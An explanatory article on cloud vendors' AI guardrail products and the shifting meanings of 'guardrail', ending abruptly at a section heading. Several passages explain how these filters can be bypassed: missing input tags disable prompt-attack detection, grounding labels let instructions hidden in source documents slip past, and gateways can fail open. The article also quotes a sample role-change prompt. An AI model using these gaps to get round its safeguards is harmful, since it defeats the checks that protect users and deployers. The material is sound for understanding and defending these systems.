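# How cloud vendors' guardrail products shape what industry means by AI safety

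## Cloud AI services and five uses of the word "guardrail"

Guardrail products are software that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs, and flags, blocks or edits whatever breaks a rule. The best-known sellers are cloud vendors, which rent out computing and AI models over the internet, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Chip makers and open-source projects also offer guardrail software. The market dates mostly from 2023, when large numbers of businesses began building chatbots and other tools on language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues.

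Companies, journalists and legislators now use "guardrail" for almost any restraint on AI, and some critics think cloud vendors' guardrail products have changed what people in industry mean by "AI safety". To judge that criticism, readers need to know a little about how businesses use rented models and how many different things are called guardrails.

### How a company builds on a rented model

A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers will usually rent a language model from a vendor rather than train its own. The model runs on the vendor's computers, and the bank's software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. When a customer asks where to invest a pension, the bank's software combines the question with instructions the bank wrote in advance ("answer only questions about our accounts"). It often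 adds passages from the bank's own documents to give the model facts to work from. The software sends all of this to the model as text and shows the customer the reply. In some applications, the model can also send the bank's software a request to look up a balance or send an email, then use the result in its next step. Developers call such a system an agent and refer to the programs it can use as tools.

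Microsoft's guide to who is responsible for what in a cloud AI service divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer holds the model and the machines that run it. The application layer is the software people see, plus its instructions and its links to data. The usage layer covers what people do with the application. A bank that rents a finished assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, leaves most of the work to the vendor. If it rents only the model, it has to build and protect much of the application itself.

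The chatbot's behaviour can be shaped at four points, the earliest of which is training. The model's developer rewards some answers and discourages others, so that the model tends, for instance, to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Every customer who rents the model gets that tendency.

The next kind of guardrail is a written instruction, which the bank can change in an afternoon but the model may not follow. *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?*, by the British digital agency dxw, recounts a staff debate in which one side says that an instruction in capital letters not to do the bad thing amounts to "asking the AI to behave".

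"Guardrail" can also mean checks around the running model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes their sequence in Amazon's product. The checks run first on the customer's question. If one finds a violation, the customer gets a message the bank prepared in advance, and AWS discards the model's work on the question. If the question passes, the checks run again on the model's answer. The software then passes the answer on unchanged, replaces it with the prepared message, or masks part of it, such as an account number. Each place where a check can run is an intervention point. For agents, Microsoft offers four: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output.

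The last use of "guardrail" is for rules that people must follow. Microsoft tells its customers that, whatever they rent, they must set usage policies, review processes and training for their own staff. The vendor also has a usage policy, which sets contractual terms on what customers may use a model for.

Developers usually combine several of these. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for safeguards that span training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the ordinary case, in which a developer trains a model to refuse harmful prompts and then filters its inputs and outputs after release. The bank's customer who gets a polite refusal may be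 unable to tell whether it came from the model's training, the bank's instructions or a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model.

### Five things that go by one name

In the cloud vendors' manuals, a guardrail is an object in a customer's account. Microsoft defines it as "a named collection of controls," which the customer assigns to a model or an agent. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to create a guardrail, test it, issue a new version and delete it. The AWS product can check for hateful or violent content, topics and words that the customer has ruled out, personal data, and statements that stray from a source document or break a set of logical rules. One of Amazon's examples is a banking application that blocks illegal investment advice. The software is separate from the model, and the customer can run its checks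 on a text without calling a model.

Researchers also use the word for behaviour that training puts into the model itself. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, distinguish guardrails trained into the model from those placed around one agent, such as prompts, monitors and runtime rules. They add a third location, the point where one party's agent acts on another's, which is where their own system works. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) contrasts training methods with "external modular guardrails", and counts filters from Nvidia, Google and IBM as external. Hyland-Wood and colleagues instead group learned classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs with training, as intrinsic guardrails. The two papers therefore differ on whether a content filter, which sorts text or images into categories such as hate or violence and acts above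 a set threshold, is external or intrinsic.

A third use of "guardrail" refers to how an organisation is run. Hunter (2026), in *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*, went through company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found ICICI Bank, a large Indian lender, reporting a "comprehensive framework of guardrails". The framework consisted of ringfenced areas for AI use, human oversight, strict controls on access to data, and procedures for governing models. Software may help with some of this, but most of it is managers deciding who may do what.

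The word can also mean law. Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University built a system of AI agents that values companies, but could not stop it from valuing the same company somewhat differently on different runs. They think no technical fix will guarantee good behaviour. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), they therefore call for guardrails around the *use* of AI, by which they mean legislation together with monitoring by the companies themselves. Their model is finance, where new laws and compliance departments followed the scandals of the 1990s. The ten guardrails that Australia's government drew up for organisations that develop or deploy AI are also duties, not software.

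Finally, journalists apply the word to a vendor's limits on its customers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) uses it for the AI developer Anthropic's refusals to let its models serve autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Because of these refusals, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. An appeals court upheld one designation, and a district judge struck down the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses the same two limits in terms of Anthropic's "usage policies".

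Some writers use the word for nearly all of these things. In *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, Krantz and Jonker include policies, technical controls and monitoring. They also count clean training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), access controls and encryption as guardrails, with governance as a "zeroth" guardrail beneath the rest. Almost the only precaution they leave out is supplying the model with trusted documents to draw on. This definition is too broad to distinguish one safeguard from another, though it may suit a company that sells products for several of the layers.

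### "We have guardrails in place"

In the bank example, a customer might complain that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable pension investment, and a spokesperson might reply, "We have guardrails in place." That statement could be true in any of the five senses of "guardrail", and in each case the bad advice could still have reached the customer.

| What the spokesperson may mean | Who can change it | How the bad advice could still get through |
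|---|---|---|
| A guardrail product | The bank, in its account with the vendor | The filter missed the wording, or nobody set up a check for investment advice |
| Refusals trained into the model | The model's developer | The training did not cover this kind of advice |
| The bank's own practice | The bank's management | No employee reads replies before customers do |
| A legal rule | A legislature or regulator | The law punishes the bank afterwards but does not stop the reply |
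| The vendor's usage limits | The vendor | The contract forbids the use, but no software enforces the term |

Misunderstandings arise when a listener takes "guardrail" in a different sense from the speaker. A regulator may picture software that stops a bad answer when the bank has only a staff policy. An engineer may have switched on a content filter for hate and violence, which has nothing to do with pensions, and the board may take this to mean that the chatbot is safe.

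Real statements are similarly ambiguous. In one filing that Hunter quotes, the software company Appian says AI needs "defined guardrails that eliminate errors and hallucinations" (a hallucination is a confident falsehood from a model). None of the five things in the table eliminates errors. In another, the drug developer Immuneering warns of harm to its business if it fails to "implement guardrails and train staff", where "guardrails" could mean software or rules. Hunter points out that the word alone doesn't indicate who is supposed to build them.

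The ambiguity matters most when something fails. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports a watchdog group's finding that some of OpenAI's protections for children did not work as intended. A company might respond to such a fault by retraining the model, tightening a filter or changing the rules for young people's accounts. These repairs differ in cost, and a parent who hears only that "guardrails failed" cannot judge whether the company has made the right one.

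### Three claims about the products

Complaints about guardrail products tend to run together, and they need different evidence.

The narrowing claim is that guardrail products have reduced "AI safety" in industry to content filtering. It holds only if the products mostly filter content, companies treat them as the main part of safety, and the products helped cause this narrowing. People have asserted the first two. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reviews systems from Meta and Nvidia, among others, and concludes that they focus "predominantly" on content, though it notes that Nvidia's system also checks execution. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often treat guardrails as "the primary safety mechanism, not a backup", because they can add and update filters without retraining a model. The causal link is harder to establish,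 because companies might have had a narrow idea of safety before they bought these products.

According to the narrowing claim, industry has lost the engineering sense of safety, meaning freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, judged for a whole system in its setting. A chatbot that politely gives a pensioner ruinous advice is unsafe in that sense, but a filter for hate and violence would let the advice through.

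According to the conflation claim, guardrail products treat safety and security as one thing. Security means protecting a system and its data against adversaries, measured against a policy the owner sets. The pension advice is a safety failure that involves no adversary. A thief who tricks the chatbot into revealing account numbers has caused a security failure, even if the text contains nothing a content filter would flag as harmful.

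The manuals give the conflation claim some support. AWS lists "Prompt Attack" as a category of harmful content, alongside hate, insults and violence. A prompt attack is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. The user may send it directly, or someone may hide it in material the model reads. Microsoft sells "safety and security guardrails" as one product and describes a "safety system" under security considerations in its responsibility guide. But grouping safety and security protections together is weak evidence that people treat them as the same concept. For the conflation claim to hold, the grouping has to affect how people specify, measure or judge the two kinds of protection.

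The influence claim is that the vendors' meaning of "guardrail" has spread beyond the companies that buy the products, into purchasing, standards and policy. This could be false even if the other two claims were true, because vendors might have changed how their customers think about safety without affecting any law or tender.

### Three tests for influence

Suppose a government publishes AI rules with the word "guardrails" in the title. The evidence supports vendor influence only if the rules use the same word as the vendors, use it to mean software that checks a running model, and have a documented link to an earlier vendor text. That link might be a vendor's consultation submission whose wording appears in the final rules, a vendor's employee on the drafting committee, or a tender that copies a product page.

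A shared word is the easiest of these to find, but it proves little on its own. "Guardrail" was in general use before the products existed. Staff at dxw who defended the word pointed out that it is in the dictionary and that people already apply it to legal and constitutional oversight. Vendors and legislators could both have taken it from ordinary speech, or the vendors could have borrowed it from politics. When President Trump rejected calls for further international rules on AI in September 2026, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (quoted by Hunter). He meant the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes people and has little in common with a content filter.

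Counting the word does not help much either. Hunter found 26 uses of "guardrails" within seven words of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in 90 days of securities filings. A single 90-day window cannot show growth, and the search does not distinguish ICICI Bank's management procedures from Appian's technical controls. It would also miss a purchasing rule that adopts the vendors' idea by demanding "input and output filtering" but never mentions guardrails.

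The product meaning is better evidence of influence, but its appearance in a text could still be a coincidence, since officials and engineers could easily think of checking a machine's inputs and outputs themselves. A documented route from a vendor to a text is no better if the text doesn't use the product meaning, because vendors send governments many submissions and governments ignore plenty of them. The claim that vendors influenced a text is strong only when the text uses the product meaning and documents show how it got there.

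## How guardrails became a product category

In 2018, several years before cloud customers had chatbots, AWS previewed Control Tower, a service for managing many AWS accounts at once, with mandatory and recommended guardrails for governing them. By then some websites were using automatic classifiers to moderate readers' comments. The AI guardrail products that appeared from 2023 shared their name with the account rules and took many of their methods from comment moderation.

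### Rules for cloud accounts

A guardrail in Control Tower was an automated rule about what people could do in their accounts, which AWS described as having "a focus on security, compliance, and cost management". Preventive guardrails blocked an action, such as creating access keys for an account's root user, the identity with the widest powers. Detective guardrails reported a problem, such as stored files that anyone on the internet could read. Once an administrator switched on a rule for a group of accounts, it applied to every account in the group, including any added later.

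The service went on general release in June 2019, and three years later AWS began to replace the word "guardrail" with "control". On May 20 AWS (2022) still announced improvements to "guardrails", but by September 1 AWS (2022) wrote of "controls, also known as guardrails". A note in the manual explained that the two terms were synonyms and that AWS wanted "to align better with industry usage and with other AWS services". Most of the older entries in AWS's *Document history* now use "control", though the code for one rule still begins with AWS-GR. AWS was abandoning "guardrail" for account rules in 2022, little more than a year before it adopted the word for AI.

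Canada's federal government used the term in much the same sense. According to its *Changes to the Policy on Service and Digital policy instrument*, it developed its Cloud Guardrails in 2019 as a minimum set of security controls for departments that rent cloud services, and made them a mandatory standard in May 2022. That November the auditor general recommended clearer responsibilities for checking compliance, and the government revised the rules. It now expects departments to implement the updates within 30 business days of getting access to a cloud account.

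Vendors took up the government's term in their own marketing. *Cloud-ready in Under 30 Days* (Carty, 2021) offered departments "guardrails from Google Cloud", and Microsoft released a tool for auditing compliance with the Canadian rules. However, AWS had used the word publicly a year before Canada did, and the government may have got it from there. Either way, a Canadian official who writes "guardrails" in an AI policy today could have learned the term from a colleague in IT security without ever having seen a guardrail product.

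### From readers' comments to model output

Content moderation tools use a different vocabulary. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help publishers deal with toxic comments by scoring each comment's likely effect on a conversation. It later handled 500 million requests a day, according to SalesTechStar's *Google's Jigsaw Announces Toxicity-Reducing API Perspective*.

Researchers soon applied Perspective, which Jigsaw had built for human comments, to language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) collected 241 papers on or using Perspective, set aside 18 critiques and sorted the other 223 by use. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, mostly by labelling the models' output. In another 29, they used it to remove toxic text from training data. Together, these make up about two fifths of the 223 papers. The service closes on December 31,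 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to falling demand for "a standalone tool specific to this area". That would fit a market in which such checks come bundled with the model, but Jigsaw doesn't mention guardrail products.

OpenAI brought moderation to the companies that build on its models. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) announced an improved "moderation endpoint", an online service that checks whether text sent by a developer is sexual, hateful or violent, or encourages self-harm. OpenAI let developers use it for free, but only on text generated through its own API. One early customer, Inworld, wanted to keep its AI characters suitable for their audiences.

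This was already close to a guardrail product, because it checked a model's output while the model ran and did so for a business customer. Microsoft's current service, Azure AI Content Safety, has a similar origin. *32 questions with Azure AI Content Safety tags*, a page on Microsoft's user forum, describes it as "previously known as Azure Content Moderator". By around October 2023, Microsoft was recommending it to developers as a possible "part of your AI safety system". The service's name changed about two years before Microsoft rebranded its content filters as guardrails.

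### The launches of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia, the chip maker, released NeMo Guardrails on April 25, 2023. The software was open source, and Nvidia also included it in a package that it sold to large companies with technical support. In the launch post, Cohen, in *Right on Track*, promised all the code that "businesses need to add safety to AI apps that generate text", and divided guardrails into three kinds:

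- **Topical** guardrails keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather.
- **Safety** guardrails are meant to keep answers accurate and appropriate. They can filter out unwanted language and restrict the chatbot to credible sources.
- **Security** guardrails limit the outside programs to which the application may connect.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) also placed jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get round a model's safety features, under security. The boundaries between topical, safety and security guardrails are not always clear. If a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable pension investment, for example, the failure is topical if the bank had ruled out investment advice, but a safety failure if the bank allows such advice and the recommendation was wrong.

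Nvidia's three headings lasted in the research literature. *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey from December 2024, repeats them, with running malicious code now listed under security. The survey describes guardrails as usually working through system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Other writers contrast such written instructions with guardrails, so researchers had adopted Nvidia's headings without agreeing on what belonged under them.

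Cohen told SiliconANGLE that language models are hard for companies to use "if you're afraid of what they might say" and that "the guardrails system solves that problem." Six months later, Nvidia's researchers were more careful in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023). The paper presents "programmable rails", which developers write, as a supplement to the "embedded rails" that training puts into a model. It also tells developers to test the rails thoroughly, especially those concerned with safety, before putting an application into service.

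Another open-source project, Guardrails AI, had the word in its name. By February 2024 there were enough such tools for a survey, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), which analysed Guardrails AI alongside Nvidia's toolkit. A footnote listed other "guardrails available in the market", including Azure AI Content Safety and offerings from Google and OpenAI. Researchers were putting these products in the category before their makers did, as Microsoft still called the settings its customers saw "content filters" and OpenAI still called its service "moderation".

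Amazon previewed its guardrail product in November 2023. It worked with every language model that customers could rent through Amazon's Bedrock service, regardless of which company had trained the model. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* gives the example of keeping a bank's chatbot from offering investment advice. The developer only had to name the topic and describe it in a sentence of ordinary English. The preview also included adjustable filters for harmful content, but the masking of personal data was still "in the works". On April 23, 2024, almost exactly a year after Nvidia's launch, AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024) announced the finished product, which added checks for personal data, banned words, criminal activity and prompt attacks. It supported only English and ran in two American regions.

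*Llama Guard* (2023), which Meta released between Amazon's two dates, introduced a language model trained to sort users' prompts and other models' replies into risk categories. The paper called the model a "safeguard" and compared it with content moderation tools on two benchmarks, one of which was OpenAI's moderation dataset. Meta let others download and adapt the model.

Later sellers' product names varied too. Google calls its product Model Armor. OpenAI kept the word "moderation" when it extended its older service to images (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*), but it has also released a separate toolkit called Guardrails.

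Some newcomers resell another company's safety checks. In UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), the automation company announced guardrails for harmful content and intellectual property leaks, both of which run on Azure AI Content Safety. Some of the apparent growth in guardrail products therefore comes from companies offering the same Microsoft classifiers through their own products.

### What buyers feared, and who wrote the rules

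Sellers first named embarrassment as a worry. Markov and colleagues wanted to reduce the chance of products "saying" the wrong thing, and Cohen made a similar appeal. Nvidia and Amazon then added the worry that a chatbot would stray off topic. Off-topic answers might be harmless in themselves, but they are no use to the company paying for the chatbot.

Compliance and data leaks became more prominent concerns when Amazon previewed its guardrail product. CIO Dive's report on the preview quoted Kathy Kay, chief information officer at Principal Financial Group, on the need to be "informed and responsible from a security and compliance perspective". It also pointed out that nervous customers were slow to adopt AI, and that tools that reassured them would help vendors avoid wasting their large investments in computing. A cloud vendor can therefore profit from a guardrail product even if the product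 itself earns little.

As the list of worries grew, sellers let customers write more of the rules. OpenAI's 2022 service applied categories from OpenAI's own content policy. Nvidia told developers they could write new rules in a few lines of code, without expertise in machine learning. Amazon promised safeguards that matched the customer's "company policies and principles".

| Product | Who set the harm categories | What the customer could decide |
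|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (2022) | OpenAI | What to do with flagged text |
| NeMo Guardrails (2023) | The developer | The rules themselves |
| Amazon's preview (2023) | Amazon | How strict each filter was, and which further topics to forbid |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta, as a starting point | Which categories to keep, change or add |
| Azure's content filters (March 2025) | Microsoft | How strict each filter was, within limits |

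Many customers had no AI policy to enter into these products. CIO Dive cited a PwC survey of 1,026 American executives in which more than half of businesses had adopted generative AI to some extent, but only a third had put governance in place for using it responsibly. If a company adopts generative AI without such governance, the vendor's default settings in effect become its policy. In March 2025, Azure's default settings blocked violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above. Any customer could make the filters stricter or more lenient, but only customers with special approval could switch them off, and Microsoft was not accepting new customers into the group that could apply for that approval.

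### Microsoft's content filters become guardrails

Microsoft's manuals show when it adopted the word "guardrails". In May 2024, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* directed customers to a "Content Filters" tab in the web portal where they set up their models, and the manual still used that name in mid-November. By March 2025, the filters had moved to a page headed "Safety + security", and Microsoft was advertising a training module on "generative AI guardrails" at the foot of the manual. By the end of June, the heading given in *How to configure content filters for models in Azure AI Foundry* was "Guardrails & controls".

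The new label thus entered Microsoft's older portal between March and June 2025, months before the newer portal appeared. On November 18, 2025, *Foundry Control Plane* (slbird, 2025) announced a "unified system of guardrails and controls" that also checked an agent's tool calls and the tools' responses. A month later, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* still directed users of the older portal, by then called "classic", to a "Content filters" tab on a page headed "Guardrails + controls".

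In the first half of 2025, the heading changed much more than the software did. The manuals from March and June describe the same four categories of harmful content, four levels of severity and default threshold. In June Microsoft gave customers sample code for a request that "has triggered Guardrails & controls", but a few lines earlier it called what customers might trigger "a content filter".

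Microsoft's older terms also remain in use behind the newer portal. Programmers who create a guardrail through Microsoft's programming interface are creating an "RAI policy" (for "responsible AI") out of content filter rules, and if they later get its name wrong, they receive the error "InvalidContentFilterPolicy". In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners choose their content filters, wait for "the guardrail to be created", and then test the "content filter". Most customers who want the protections off must now apply to Microsoft for "Modified Guardrails", but American government customers still ask for "Modified Content Filtering".

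Microsoft has also renamed Azure AI Content Safety and now sells it as part of "Foundry Safety", under the heading "Build robust guardrails for generative AI".

This sequence only partly fits the narrowing claim. Microsoft gave its content filters a broader name and within months added checks on what agents do with their tools, so the product's scope was growing. But a customer who came across the word "guardrails" in June 2025 would have found much the same filters as in March, and might reasonably have concluded that guardrails and content filters were the same thing.

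### Why so many sellers chose the word

Customer demand explains why vendors built these products better than it explains why they called them guardrails. AWS justified its general release by writing that customers "want to further tailor interactions". This is a seller's account of its own market, but it agrees with what Kay told CIO Dive. However, Kay did not ask for guardrails in the passage CIO Dive quoted.

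At least one buyer did use the word "guardrails". Simon Chapman, director of digital architecture at an Australian education department that tried out a chatbot with nearly 1,500 students, complained that public chatbots had "no guardrails around how students might interact with" them. The remark appears in Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, a promotional article whose writer also uses "guardrails" for Microsoft's system, so it is hard to tell whether the customer or the vendor introduced the term.

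Imitation best explains why Microsoft adopted the word "guardrails". When it changed its heading, Nvidia and Amazon had both been selling "guardrails" for more than a year, outside researchers had already classed Microsoft's filters as guardrails, and the filters themselves had hardly changed. Microsoft gives no reason for the switch in its manuals, but cloud vendors do sometimes rename things to match the rest of the market, as AWS acknowledged when it replaced "guardrail" with "control" in 2022.

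The case for imitation is weaker for Amazon. Its preview came seven months after Nvidia's launch, which was enough time to copy, but AWS had used the word "guardrails" for account rules since 2018 and had no need to borrow it. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) traces the underlying idea to research from before 2023 that may not have used the term.

The third explanation is that the metaphor was already familiar. People had long applied "guardrail" to legal and constitutional limits, as the word's defenders at dxw noted, and CIO Dive described Amazon's preview as part of a push "to set guardrails around AI development" without explaining the phrase. This familiarity made the name easy to sell, but it doesn't explain the timing. The metaphor was just as familiar in 2022, when OpenAI chose "moderation", and in 2024, when Microsoft still used "content filters".

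For the cloud vendors, account rules are a closer precedent than politics. An administrator sets a rule once, and software applies it to everyone below. Control Tower's split between preventive and detective rules has a counterpart in Microsoft's AI guardrails, which can either block a text or merely label it. But an administrator who learned the word "guardrail" from Control Tower may expect more certainty from an AI guardrail than a classifier can give. A rule against creating root access keys tests for one definite action, while a content filter has to classify text by its meaning and will sometimes block a harmless question or pass a harmful answer.

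## What the products check, and how

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot, "Should I move my pension into gold?" The bank rents the chatbot's model through Amazon and doesn't allow it to give investment advice. Several checks, which work in very different ways, determine whether the customer gets an answer. Some estimate how likely a text is to be hateful or violent, others search it for exact words, and one of Amazon's translates the chatbot's answers into formal logic.

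### One question's route through a guardrail

The bank's software sends AWS the question, along with the bank's standing instructions and any documents the model will need. AWS runs every check the bank has switched on, in parallel to reduce the delay. Each check produces a result, such as a confidence level for violence, and the bank's settings determine what happens next. Here the check for forbidden topics finds investment advice, so the customer sees the refusal the bank wrote in advance, and the bank pays for the checks but not for the model.

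A question about the monthly account fee would pass the first round of checks. If the second round then blocked the model's answer, the bank would still pay for the answer and both rounds of checks.

The bank can record what a check finds without blocking the text, which Microsoft calls annotating. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* recommends this monitoring mode for testing a guardrail before it affects anyone. In the same April 2025 announcement, AWS introduced the option to run a check only on inputs or only on outputs, which saves time but leaves the other unchecked.

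Logging can undo some of the protection. If the customer logs calls to the model, blocked content appears in the log as plain text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. The bank's engineers may therefore be able to read an account number that a filter kept off the screen. AWS suggests switching off the log, but the bank would then lose the record it needs to investigate a wrongly blocked question.

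The checks can also fail. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting a company's systems, offers a gateway that sends model traffic through Amazon's checks. If Amazon's service fails or takes too long, the gateway rejects the request by default. A customer can choose to "fail open" instead, which lets traffic continue unchecked until the service recovers.

Even when they work as designed, the checks do not cover all the text. Amazon's filters skip "reasoning content", the working that some models write before an answer, and by default they also skip the developer's standing instructions. For the prompt attack filter, the developer has to mark which text came from the user. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains why with the example of a banking chatbot. The bank's instruction begins "You are banking assistant", and a user's attack looks similar because it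 begins "You are a chemistry expert". In two of the ways a program can call a model, the filter does nothing about prompt attacks if those marks are missing, so a bank could have it switched on and still get no protection from it.

### Classifiers and their thresholds

Most checks for harmful content are classifiers, models that learn from examples to sort text into categories. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a simple version. The software splits a text into sentences and scores each one for hate speech, abuse and profanity. The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the filter flags any sentence whose score reaches it. A threshold of 0.1 catches more abuse than one of 0.9 but also flags more harmless sentences.

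Amazon and Microsoft both give customers settings called Low, Medium and High, but Amazon's filter classifies text by confidence that it is harmful, while Microsoft's classifies it by how severe the harm is. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a statement classified as hateful with high confidence, violent with medium confidence and insulting with low confidence.

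| Setting | What Amazon's filter blocks | What Microsoft's filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Text it classes as harmful with high confidence | Text of low, medium or high severity |
| Medium | Text it classes as harmful with medium or high confidence | Text of medium or high severity |
| High | Text it classes as harmful with low, medium or high confidence | Text of high severity only |

An administrator who moved from Amazon to Microsoft and kept everything on High would go from the strictest setting to the most lenient. The settings also measure different things, since Amazon's are based on the classifier's confidence that content is harmful and Microsoft's on how severe the harm is. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." A Microsoft filter on Medium lets that through. Amazon's classifier would probably label it an insult with high confidence, and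 might block it on any setting except None.

Microsoft's manual contradicts itself about which severity threshold is strictest. It describes Low as flagging "content at low severity and higher" but labels it the least restrictive setting. It labels High the most restrictive, although High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft repeats the contradiction on its page about guardrails for agents, where it also attributes wrongly blocked text to a High setting in the troubleshooting advice. The descriptions are more likely to be right than the labels, because Microsoft's older manuals for these filters describe blocking at low, medium and high severity as the strictest configuration. A customer can check by setting the threshold to High and seeing whether text of medium severity is blocked.

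The strictest setting is not always the safest for users. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm is a message from someone whose friend has died by suicide, who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A service that blocked everything from low severity upwards would block that request for advice. Even a filter that blocked only medium severity and above could block parts of an ordinary lesson on a school's history chatbot, because Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it.

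Results also depend on the language. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for these four harms on eight languages, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. IBM's filters detect harmful content only in English. In June 2025, AWS introduced a "Standard" tier that covers up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). Customers can use it only if they let AWS process their text in more than one AWS region.

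### Topics, words and personal data

Amazon's customers can block a specific topic by describing it in English. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, they can define up to 30 topics, each with a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. AWS's sample phrases for investment advice include "Should I invest in gold?"

Good definitions are hard to write. AWS's example covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations about the management or allocation of funds" with the aim of earning returns. Read literally, that includes a customer's question about which of the bank's savings accounts pays the most interest. AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition, so the bank cannot add "except our savings accounts". It has to find a narrower wording and test it.

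Word lists are much cruder because they ignore meaning. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that lets a customer block up to 10,000 words or short phrases by exact match. AWS also maintains a separate list of profanities. Customers can use the filter to keep competitors' names out of a chatbot's answers, but a bank that blocked the name of its rival Chase might also block advice on how to chase a late payment.

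Amazon detects personal data with a model that uses context to identify items such as names and addresses, and with a search for patterns the customer specifies, such as account numbers with a fixed number of digits. The filter can then reject the whole text or replace the sensitive part with a label like NAME-1. Until April 2025, Amazon could only reject prompts that contained personal data, which was awkward for businesses whose customers give their names when they ask for help. IBM sets the threshold for its personal data filter at 0.8, and customers cannot change it.

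None of these methods tests whether an answer is true. If the chatbot misstates a fee, they all let the answer through as long as it is polite, names no competitor and reveals no one's address.

### Checking answers against documents and rules

Amazon's "contextual grounding check" compares an answer with documents that the customer supplies. It gives separate scores for grounding (whether the answer follows from the documents) and relevance to the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Japan, and the source text says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

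AWS also gives a banking example that is closer to the mistakes a chatbot might make. The bank's document lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, but the chatbot tells a customer that this is the card's *transaction* charge. The answer is ungrounded even though the figure is in the document. If the bank has set the threshold at 0.7, AWS blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either measure. A higher threshold is stricter here, whereas a lower one is stricter in IBM's content filter.

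The comparison is only as reliable as the documents. If the bank's list of fees is out of date, the check treats an answer that repeats an old fee as grounded and a correct answer from another source as ungrounded. AWS's default "Classic" tier also lowers the score for reasonable inferences that the source does not state.

Turning on the grounding check can also weaken Amazon's other filters. The developer has to label the source text and the user's question so that the software can distinguish them. The other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, skip text with either label unless the developer adds another label to have it checked. An attacker who hid instructions in one of the bank's source documents could therefore get them past the prompt attack filter even when it was on and working.

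Automated Reasoning, also from Amazon, checks answers against logical rules. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and AWS's software extracts rules from it for the company to review. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the handbook yields this rule:

(works full-time AND months of service > 12) ⇒ eligible for parental leave

An employee then says they have worked full-time for the past 18 months and asks the chatbot whether this is enough for parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models each translate the exchange into logic: full-time is true, months of service is 18, and the claim is that the employee is eligible. A solver, software that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the translation with the rule and returns "valid". If the chatbot had answered no, the claim would have contradicted the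 rule and the solver would have returned "invalid".

The rule makes some employees eligible but doesn't exclude the rest. Suppose a part-time employee with six months' service asks the same question and the chatbot again answers yes. This employee doesn't meet the rule's condition, so the rule implies nothing about them, and the chatbot's claim could be either true or false. In AWS's terms, the result is "satisfiable", not "invalid". To catch the mistake, the company needs another rule stating that nobody else is eligible, because a solver doesn't infer this the way people reading a handbook do.

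The mathematical reasoning is sound only after the translation step. If the company describes a variable as how long the employee has worked, without specifying months, the language models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. AWS measures confidence by how many of the models agree on a translation, and the customer chooses how much agreement to require. But the models can agree on a wrong translation, and the solver would then apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts.

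AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the other limits. The checks work only in American English, don't protect against prompt attacks, and report their findings without blocking anything. They also ignore anything the rules don't cover. For example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's ..." may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

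### Nvidia's scripted dialogues

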